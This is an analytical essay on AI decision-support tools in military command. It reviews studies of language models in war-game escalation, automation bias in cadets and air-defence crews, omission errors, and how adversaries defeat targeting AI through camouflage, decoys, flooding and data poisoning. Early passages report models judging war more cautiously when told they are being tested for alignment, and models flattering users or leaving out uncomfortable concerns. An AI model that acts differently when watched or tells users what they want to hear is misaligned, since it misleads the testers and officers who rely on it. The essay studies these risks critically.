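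Language models became much less willing to start a war when told they were being tested for alignment, according to *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Twenty models rated their willingness from 0 to 100, given forecasts of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. The average was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced it to 7.3, and every model's score fell.

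The sentence also changed which facts most influenced the answers. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the most influence on 12, mainly because the chance of success and public support lost influence. The models did not clearly give more weight to civilians. A military that tests a model with obvious test prompts may therefore see different advice from what its officers will get.

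Officers may also reveal which answer they want, for example by asking for "the case for striking tonight." *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classifies the ways models give in to users, and several of them work as filters. A model may leave out a concern because raising it would be uncomfortable, or express more confidence than the evidence supports because the user sounds confident.

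Evidence on how often this happens comes from civilian advice. *PARROT* (2025) summarises a benchmark of 11 models and more than 10,000 queries, in which the models affirmed users far more than human advisers did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more sycophantic than human ones (5.68 against 4.81), though neither changed what people did when money was at stake. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found flattering language, but the model's advice improved accuracy on average when there was a correct answer. These results make it likely that a military model would sometimes favour the plan its user already preferred, but they can't show how often this would happen or how much it would matter.

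### From simulated leaders to staff tools

A staff tool works from documents, doctrine and its own instructions, and officers edit what it produces. Any of these could weaken or strengthen a tilt, so Jensen and colleagues want militaries to test the complete system separately. Drinkall thinks tendencies in public models could survive military retraining, and lists a planning model that Scale AI built by retraining Meta's Llama 3. That makes the LLaMA results worth following up, but Drinkall did not test the military version.

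Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results weaken the claim that escalation is built into language models, but they tested only one model in one scenario, with ten runs per setting. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score could mean better judgment or just passivity.

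Many of these studies lack a human comparison, so GLM's 23 percent might be more or less than a group of officers would recommend. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, partly fill this gap by giving six models the same briefings and options as students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation alone doesn't distinguish models from people. The students were not experienced commanders, and agreeing with them doesn't prove that a model's advice is good.

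The models' explanations in those exercises mostly stressed stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little reasoning about what an adversary might do. An officer who reads only the explanation could mistake a severe option for a mild one.

Results also go out of date quickly. Drinkall tested GPT-4o in 2025, and less than a year later Chupilkin tested GPT-5.6. Figures for particular models are a poor guide to the models a headquarters will use next year. It is more useful to know that models differ a lot and that their advice depends on details of the prompt, since both findings have held across several generations.

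### One model in many headquarters

A consistent tilt is more dangerous than random error of the same size. Suppose a model gives bad advice on a certain kind of question 20 percent of the time, at random. A staff that asks each question five times and takes the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 6 percent. If the model gets the same 20 percent of questions wrong every time, asking again doesn't help, and five matching answers may make the staff more confident. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it recommended nuclear use most often.

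The same applies across headquarters. Suppose ten of them face similar ambiguous convoys, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly recommending a strike. On average, one will make the mistake, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the chance that six or more headquarters make it is about one in 7,000. If all ten use the same model and inherit the same error, the chance that all ten make it is one in ten. A commander who called another headquarters for a second opinion would then get the same bad advice in different words.

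Officers have shared blind spots too, since they attend the same schools and read the same doctrine. But they bring different experience, and advice from a shared model may reduce that variety. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people's choices became more alike after they consulted a model. This helps when the model is right but leaves fewer dissenters to notice when it is wrong.

Using a second company's model helps only where the two models differ. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of 28 pairs of models on escalation, but only 5 of 28 on how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme. They found none on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons itself, because nearly every answer was no. Agreement between two models doesn't by itself show that their answer is sound, because they may share a bias from similar training.

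Whoever finds a shared tilt can at least correct it in every headquarters at once. To find it, testers would need to ask the complete system the kinds of questions officers ask, vary the wording, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. An update can also spread a new tilt to every headquarters on the same day.

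## How people judge what the system shows them

An officer who receives a ranked list or a model's summary still has to decide how far to trust it. People may trust it too much, which is called automation bias, or reject its advice when the evidence favours following it, which is called algorithm aversion. Most experiments test how people weigh advice they can see, and very few test whether people notice that something is missing.

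### West Point cadets and the public

The most direct evidence on soldiers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took the test in May 2025. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey in nine countries, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

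All participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After most answers, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether this advice was right.

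The researchers measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the researchers looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, cadets followed the bad advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

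Cadets also paid more attention than the young public sample to how good the adviser was supposed to be. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing and training" as for one still in training, while the public sample made almost no distinction between the two.

The study can't show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were more common, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

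Kahn and colleagues report almost no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and the public. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate aversion by a lot, because they seem to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so we would expect about 524 rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516. If they had counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, the total would be about half that.

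The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If the cadets did as well as they had in practice, they were already right in about 199 of those, which leaves 59 in which the advice could have corrected them. They switched in about 29 of those 59, or half. The same calculation for the public gives about a fifth. Cadets may therefore have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at refusing bad advice, but this estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and the numbers are small.

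### The nine-country survey

The public sample came from an earlier experiment with the same task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 percent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how switching after AI advice varied with people's background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers suggest that complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot are aware of its limits.

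This is plausible, but the evidence is limited at the top of the scale because few participants scored high. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching also isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The figures of 20, 25 and 16 percent combine cases of good and bad advice, so the low rate among the best informed could reflect either sound judgment or stubbornness.

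Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and could allow less time. They changed their answers most often when the adviser was a well-trained human analyst. But when the adviser was still in training, they listened more to the AI than to the human.

### Why people over-trust some advice and reject other advice

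A machine's record can raise or lower people's trust in it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That makes sense, because someone who has checked a machine 99 times and found it right each time has little reason to check again. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after noticing it fail.

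People's self-confidence matters too. In the nine-country survey, those who did better in practice switched less often. This is sensible if they really are good at the task, but the same confidence can lead them to reject a correction they need.

Job experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

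Experienced professionals went wrong more than half the time, while the cadets followed bad advice in only about one case in twelve. This is probably partly because the tasks differ. A cadet could compare a wing tip with a guide and see that the AI was mistaken, but reading a mammogram takes judgment, and a confident suggestion can change how a doctor sees it. Much military intelligence work is more like reading a mammogram. An officer deciding whether twelve trucks are carrying rockets or flour, for example, has no guide to check them against.

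Telling people that a machine makes mistakes can help if the warning is strong enough. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, warned participants about cancer-detection software before they searched mammograms with it. The first, milder warning made no difference, but a stronger one with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance.

All of these results are about misjudging visible advice, so they leave open how people respond when an option is missing.

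### The Vincennes and the Patriot crews

Crews of two similar American air-defence systems, the Navy's AEGIS and the Army's Patriot, have made opposite mistakes in war. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, help identify them, and can fire with or without a person's approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used them.

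In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft, and the ship fired. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

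It is not clear what the crew were thinking. The West Point paper treats the case as algorithm aversion, meaning that the crew rejected the system's information. The 2024 comparison says only that they did not seem to recognise the information, which could mean that they misread it under stress. In either case, the system had the right answer and the crew could have used it, so this was not an omission.

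The two Patriot shootdowns in the 2003 invasion of Iraq killed three people. The system misidentified the aircraft, and the crews believed it. In some of that year's Patriot incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and someone did. Army guidance from the year before had made automatic engagement the default. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews a reason to trust it.

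The Patriot case is a little less clear-cut, because the electronic system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones had also failed, leaving a gap in the data. But the crews still misjudged an aircraft that was on the screen, even though holding fire was an option and human observations contradicted the classification.

The Navy gave more weight to human judgment and taught its sailors that their equipment might be faulty, while the Army encouraged its crews to rely on theirs. Training crews to distrust their equipment in general might therefore have saved the aircraft over Iraq, but it would not have helped the Vincennes, whose crew needed to trust the system more.

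### Noticing what the system did not flag

Psychologists call it an "omission error" when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, though the evidence is usually still available on another instrument. This is narrower than "omission" as used so far, which means that a fact or option never reaches the person. The West Point experiment tested neither, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

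*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that did test it. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a target centred in a simple flight simulator while watching several gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response, but it failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. The students knew that the aid could miss events and that the gauges were always accurate.

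Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Elsewhere the report gives the first group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, which would mean slightly fewer misses. The gauges were on the screen the whole time, so the students with the aid had mostly stopped watching them closely.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, but lost some of this advantage on the events it missed or got wrong. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the missed events are. The average counts every missed gauge equally, but a commander would give up several routine successes to avoid bombing one school.

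Skitka then tried to reduce the errors in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students who learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training. But students still missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither this training, a second person, nor the word "Verify" next to each instruction reduced that number.

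This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to catch omissions by adding a second reviewer or a warning label. However, the students weren't professionals, and the second person in each pair also had a page of multiplication problems to do. A reviewer whose only job was to look for missed events might therefore do better.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people searching mammograms also missed many cancers when the software marked the wrong place or marked nothing. People missed 26 percent of cancers when marks appeared automatically, compared with 32 percent when they chose whether to consult the software. But automatic marks also produced more false alarms, 30 percent against 17 percent. Patterson and Kunar (2024) suggest in *The message matters* that bright marks on an image may worsen over-reliance because they capture attention.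 Maven's yellow boxes might have the same effect on an analyst watching drone video, although these experiments didn't test that.

In both the simulator and the mammograms, the missed item was still in view. People have a harder task when the item isn't on the screen. The nearest test is a medical study described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), in which Biro and colleagues planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

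The physicians were therefore no worse at spotting gaps than false statements, but they missed most of both. They also had the advantage of knowing roughly what a complete reply to a patient should contain. A commander who reads three plans may have no idea that a fourth was possible.

Language models reviewing clinical notes were particularly bad at noticing omissions, and worse at it than people. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including changes to the prompt and several votes per note, but none made the models reliable enough to be useful. A headquarters that used a second model to check the first one's summaries might catch some false statements and still miss what the summaries left out.

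None of these experiments removed the best option from a list and recorded whether people asked for others. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving two groups of officers the same briefing, removing the best plan from one group's list, and counting how many in each group rejected the list or asked what else the staff had considered. Until someone does this, the claim that officers fail to notice missing options rests on reasoning and on evidence from related fields.

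### When a shorter list helps

Taking options away can also improve people's decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. Each turn, the player put out one burning tile. Fire could then spread from the others to healthy neighbouring tiles, more easily where there were more trees.

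An AI trained on 150,000 simulated games scored every burning tile on how useful it would be to put it out. The system scaled these scores from 0 to 1 and let the player choose only tiles whose scores were within a set gap of the best one. The researchers varied this gap. When it was 0, the player could normally choose only the top tile, so in effect the AI made the decision. When it was 1, the player could choose any burning tile.

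Players did best at a distance of about 0.1, where their results were 29.65 percent better than those of people playing without help and 2.31 percent better than the AI's. The researchers measured results by the number of tiles that caught fire, so for every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the AI alone would have lost about 72 and players with the shortened list about 70.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI, which would have done nearly as well playing alone. But when people were given a few good choices, they picked slightly better ones on average than the ones the AI ranked highest. They also didn't need to work out when to trust the AI, which people in the automation-bias experiments found difficult.

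This is good evidence that narrowing the choice isn't harmful in itself, but the conditions were favourable. The AI was much better at the game than unaided players. Its score measured what the players were trying to achieve, and it was trained under the rules of the real game. The researchers also tested many distances on people to find the one that worked best. A planning program that leaves civilian deaths out of its score could fail to measure what the commander is trying to achieve, and that failure alone would mean a shorter list kept the commander away from better plans.

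Blocked tiles stayed on the screen in a faded colour, so players could see what the system had ruled out. Straitouri and colleagues tested how well people do when a system removes options, but not whether people notice a removal that nobody tells them about. They point out that a toy game may not represent real decisions.

### A thousand targets in a day

The participants who identified aircraft had at most ten seconds for their first answer. Reviewers in a headquarters usually have longer, but how much longer depends on the number of targets and staff. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds. According to CSIS, that was ten times as many as was possible before.

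People work in parallel, so the attention each target got wasn't necessarily 86 seconds. The table gives the staff time available per target if everyone works without a break and does nothing else.

| People working at any moment | 100 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 7 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 4 hours 48 minutes | 29 minutes |
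| 2,000 | 480 hours | 48 hours |

Twenty reviewers on duty at all times could each spend about 29 minutes per target. If the twenty work eight-hour shifts, only about seven are on duty at once, and the time falls to about 10 minutes. That is still far longer than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer reported spending on each name from Lavender. If every target needs two separate reviews, the time for each review halves.

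These figures apply only to the decisions people made that day. Staffs had prepared many of the targets earlier, and officials were trying to update thousands of records before the war. At four hours per target, 20 people would need 25 eight-hour days to work through 1,000 targets, which a command can do if it starts early enough. The building in Minab had been on file for years, so the pace on the first day can't by itself explain why its record was wrong.

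With moving targets, nobody can check weeks in advance whether a missile launcher will be parked beside a hospital. The review has to fit into the time before the launcher moves again, which may be less than the average in the table.

In the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 cell of more than 2,000 that handled time-critical targets. If each group had to deal with 1,000 targets in a day, the larger one would have about 48 hours of staff time per target and the smaller one about 29 minutes.

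But that ratio exaggerates the loss of scrutiny, because many of the 2,000 people were probably collecting and moving data. If Drew Cukor's rough figure of 3 percent of staff time for analysis applied to the 2003 cell, each target would have received about 86 minutes of analysis. Twenty people could give each target at most 29 minutes, even if software gathered all the data. Analysis would then fall by about two-thirds rather than 99 percent.

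How much this matters depends on what a reviewer can do in the time available. Half an hour is probably enough to compare a target record with recent satellite images if both are already on the screen. It may not be enough to get a drone over the site or find an analyst who knows the district. The aircraft experiments can't show how much more accurate reviewers would be with thirty minutes instead of ten, because participants worked in seconds and already had all the information they would get.

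## How an adversary can manipulate the filter

The school in Minab ended up on a target list because Americans neglected their own records. An opponent can cause similar errors on purpose, without access to the commander. The main ways are hiding from sensors, building decoys that score highly, flooding the system with false signals, and corrupting the data the model learns from.

### Hiding

Some things escape notice because no sensor collects useful data on them. *Russian Forces Deploy Artificial Trees to Mask Antennas From Ukrainian Drones* (Khomenko, 2026) describes radio antennas inside plastic frames shaped like trees and logs. In 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft (Singer, 2025, *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready*). Collection fails in both cases, and the commander sees only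 woodland or ordinary traffic.

An adversary can also escape notice when the system ranks the relevant footage low. In a training exercise, Talbert was on the red team, which played the enemy and used an AI system to watch a hotel's cameras. Someone from the opposing team left through a side exit with their head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The model didn't recognise the person, so it ranked that camera's feed below feeds with more confident matches. When data from another sensor later suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised their uneven walk.

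Nothing had looked wrong on the screen, and the analyst could recover the match only because the footage still existed. Talbert's account is first-hand, but it is one anecdote, offered as an illustration and not as proof. A guard watching a dozen screens might have missed the same person.

In June 2026, photos on social media showed Russian trucks painted with zebra stripes and swirls. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* quotes experts who think the paint is aimed at the software in Ukrainian drones, because striped trucks don't look like the images it was trained on. The photos are good evidence of the stripes, but the experts inferred their purpose, and the report gives no figures on whether they work. The stripes probably make a truck easier for a person to spot, and people still fly most of these drones remotely, according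 to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). The laboratory's Todd Humphreys also says in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that any one pattern has a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the model on thousands of new images.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how much camouflage and retraining affect object detection. They trained a model on 360 ordinary photographs of 15 types of military vehicle and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Then they used an image generator to add camouflage to copies of the training photographs and trained the model again. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how well the model locates and names a vehicle.

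| Camouflage in the test photographs | Ordinary training | Training with artificial camouflage added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All types together | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The extra training recovered a little under half of the overall loss. It didn't help with multispectral camouflage, which can also hide a vehicle from heat sensors and radar. The researchers raised the score for multispectral camouflage to 79.8 by tuning the image generator on 14 examples and using more artificial images, but the score for all types together fell to 64.9. Preparing a model for one disguise can therefore leave it weaker against others.

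The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were usually clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, so a commander relying on this model would more often see a vehicle mislabeled than have one missed entirely. The results come from one model and a small test set, and they may not apply to a drone filming from far away.

A model may also report high confidence when it is performing poorly. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Air Force Times. No enemy was involved, and the general who described the program said it had been trained on the wrong data.

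### Decoys that score highly

When an adversary uses a decoy, the sensors work properly, but the algorithm scores the decoy as a real target. The commander sees a promising target and, after the strike, what looks like a success.

Russia has fitted mock missiles to some of its Shahed attack drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. A few Shaheds have carried real air-to-air missiles since late 2025, so defenders have good reason to treat one carrying a missile as urgent. A fake missile therefore makes an ordinary drone a higher priority. The Ukrainian electronics specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says everyone will try to destroy such an "important" target.

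Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, from December 2026, describes dummy launchers placed in plain view near much better hidden real ones. A drone crew that finds a dummy may stop searching, but the Ukrainians had identified this one, so it had failed at least once. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a Russian video of a strike on what appeared to be a Ukrainian rocket launcher but was a decoy designed by Victor Talanov, who has an interest in advertising it. Because the intended victims tend to report decoys that failed and the makers tend to report ones that worked, these reports don't give a success rate.

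Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue force fired on Red's artillery and saw plumes rise from the "destroyed" guns. The organisers then stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had lost more than half of its fire units. Red's commander explained that decoy guns and imitated troop signatures had misled Blue's AI-assisted targeting and drawn fire that exposed Blue's positions.

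This account comes from the winner of the exercise, and it doesn't separate the software's mistakes from those of Blue's officers. Talbert also mentions exercises in the Gobi with losses of about half, but cites open-source accounts, perhaps the same ones, so this adds little confirmation.

Decoys can fool people even when no AI is involved. During a NATO exercise in 1987, a helicopter pilot hovered 200 metres from a decoy and reported its position for several minutes without finding the real tanks nearby, according to The Diplomat (2020). Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, calls decoys' effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result" in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The evidence that decoys draw fire is much better than the evidence that they fool ranking software.

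### Flooding

An opponent who can send enough decoys doesn't need very good ones. Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine are the best-documented case. ABC News' *Operation False Target* reported in late 2024 that more than half of the drones were unarmed decoys that radar could not tell apart from armed ones. Maurin cites a similar share and puts the price of a decoy below $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Two Ukrainian military sources confirm in Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* that Ukraine also uses decoy drones against Russian air defences.

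Suppose 50 armed drones approach a city whose defenders have 60 interceptors that never miss. The defenders can stop every drone. If 50 identical decoys join the attack, the 60 interceptors will stop about 30 of the armed drones, and about 20 will get through.

An adversary can keep relevant people on a target list from being reviewed by adding false entries. In an invented example, software passes on a list of 1,890 people, 900 of them relevant, to an officer who has time to review 480. In random order, the officer sees about 229 relevant people. If an adversary adds another 1,890 false entries that score just as well, the officer sees about 114. The software's recall doesn't change, because it still passes on the same 900 relevant people.

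Flooding is the easiest of these attacks to notice, because the queue grows and the staff fall behind. Raising the threshold, the obvious response, also removes real items that scored no better than the false ones. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that even crude decoys can help against an advanced enemy, since processing power and staff are always limited. Chinese military writers discuss using electromagnetic noise to tie up an enemy's computers, according to Defense One. Their writing is evidence of what they intend, but not of how well the method would work.

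### Corrupting the data

Data poisoning means putting false or misleading examples into the data a model learns from. It happens before the battle and may be the hardest form of manipulation to notice, because a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests and fail only in the cases the attacker chose.

*The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), an article about business software, says that fewer than 300 poisoned files can be enough to mislead a language model. Military data should be harder to reach, but Breaking Defense has reported that good training data are so scarce that organisations share datasets widely, which gives a deceiver an early advantage. Defense One cites a 2024 study in which Chinese military researchers list data pollution among their techniques. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly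 poison its adversaries' training data. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) also describes data corruption as a possible military strategy.

There is plenty of interest in these attacks, but the public evidence for them is weaker than for any other method here. *SABER*, a page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Researchers had mostly tested attacks in laboratories with full access to the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). However, an attacker would keep a successful operation secret, so the lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring.

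Retraining a model on new camouflage may give an opponent another way to manipulate it, because the opponent can influence what the new images show. If analysts label decoys as real launchers, the next version of the model will learn to look for decoys. An opponent could also bypass the model and falsify a database record like the one for the school in Minab.

### Decision space as a domain of war

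Annett wants the US military to treat decision space as a domain of warfare, and argues that power comes increasingly from shaping the choices each side has and less from amassing force alone. According to Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (2026), Chinese strategists also consider decision-support systems central to what they call intelligentized warfare.

Much of the manipulation available to an adversary is old. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) explains that under US doctrine a deception must lead the enemy commander to a specific action, or to inaction, because a false belief alone achieves nothing. Theorists distinguish deception that adds ambiguity, so that the enemy hesitates, from deception that makes one wrong answer look certain. Either kind can narrow a commander's choices.

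The emphasis on tempo goes back at least to John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) extends Boyd by arguing that a force must also keep its understanding current while it carries out a decision. Automated sensing was already a target during the Vietnam War, when American computers processed data from sensors in the jungles of Laos and the enemy "easily spoofed" the system, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

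Software now selects more of the information that reaches a commander. US doctrine normally treats the enemy's intelligence system as a channel for reaching the commander, but Ryan and Singer expect deceivers to target the algorithms as well. Traditional deception has to make a commander believe something false, such as that an attack will come from the north. But if software ranks the evidence of a southern attack five-hundredth, the commander may never consider the south. An opponent with a similar model can also test a disguise on it thousands of times, which isn't possible with a human commander.

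Calling decision space a "domain" is less convincing. Almost every military action affects what the enemy can choose, so it is hard to say what would fall outside the domain. Annett also doesn't distinguish removing an option from hiding it. Destroying a bridge removes the option of crossing it, but an opponent who is tricked into thinking an intact bridge is destroyed can recover that option by sending a scout. Annett doesn't test the essay's claim against any battle or experiment.

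### When the opponent runs out of options

An opponent's politicians may be the people most likely to stop a war, yet Annett counts it as an advantage that they get less time to step in. Suppose a government in a crisis can withdraw, negotiate, wait, or launch a small or large strike. Its adversary's fake attack preparations make waiting look fatal, false radar tracks make withdrawal look unsafe, and jamming delays an offer of talks. Only the two strikes are left. The adversary may have hoped to cause paralysis, but it can't see the other side's screens, so it doesn't know which options remain.

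The evidence for this danger comes more from reasoning than from documented cases. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in such systems could cause unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control. Older deception theory contains a similar warning. Ryan and Singer list ten maxims from a 1981 CIA project, one of which, "The Monkey's Paw", holds that deception can have unwanted side effects.

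Annett recognises the risk of escalation and wants militaries to measure how well they can control it. Humans would still approve decisions that commit a country to a course of action. These measures are sensible, but they mostly govern the side that adopts them and don't restore an option that the opponent can no longer see.

### Whether more sensors help

One reply is that an opponent who fools one sensor will struggle to fool several. Suppose three sensors each report 90 percent of real launchers and mistake 30 percent of decoys for real ones, and their errors are independent.

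| Rule for reporting a launcher | Real launchers reported | Decoys reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90% | 30% |
| All three agree | 73% | 3% |
| At least two agree | 97% | 22% |
| Any one is enough | 99.9% | 66% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree rejects most decoys but makes hiding easier, since an opponent has to evade only one sensor. Requiring two to agree rejects more decoys than a single sensor does and also makes hiding harder. But if all three always make the same mistakes, every rule gives the same 90 and 30 percent as a single sensor, and the extra sensors raise confidence without improving accuracy.

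The hotel exercise supports the reply, because a second sensor exposed the first one's mistake. But checking can also reveal information to the enemy. In January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might have captured. Two minutes later, two soldiers came out to check, along with an unarmed person who was apparently a prisoner. A Ukrainian drone was watching, so the Ukrainians learned who held the trench.

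Ryan and Singer call the general rule Jones's Lemma, after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones. Deception gets harder as the victim gains more sources of information, but it becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more of them. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes an exercise in which a US Army unit combined inflatable guns with false radio signals. A camera and a radio receiver work in completely different ways, but here both would have supported the same false conclusion. The unit's opponents attacked and revealed their own positions.

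Using several models helps less if they learned from similar images. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage designed to fool some detectors also fooled others that weren't used to design it. The method edits flat images and doesn't model a vehicle's full shape, so the result shows that models can share a weakness, but not how often this would happen in war.

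More sensors don't help when everyone correctly observes an adversary's troops but misreads their purpose, because the sensors would only confirm that the troops are there. In 2024, Ukraine openly moved troops to its Sumy region, ostensibly to defend it, and then sent them across the border into Russia's Kursk region. Egypt similarly passed off its preparations for the 1973 war with Israel as a routine exercise.

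## Whether the commander still decides

Commanders keep the right to say yes or no even when algorithms filter their options or an adversary tampers with the filters, but they can still lose control over what happens. Economists have a model of how this occurs in ordinary organisations, and most of it applies to headquarters that use software.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For example, a company's executives have formal authority over its divisions, but they often rubber-stamp the projects the divisions propose.

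In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects, or do nothing. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one blindly. Both investigate, and the superior learns the value of every project with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. The superior picks their favourite if they are informed, and otherwise accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

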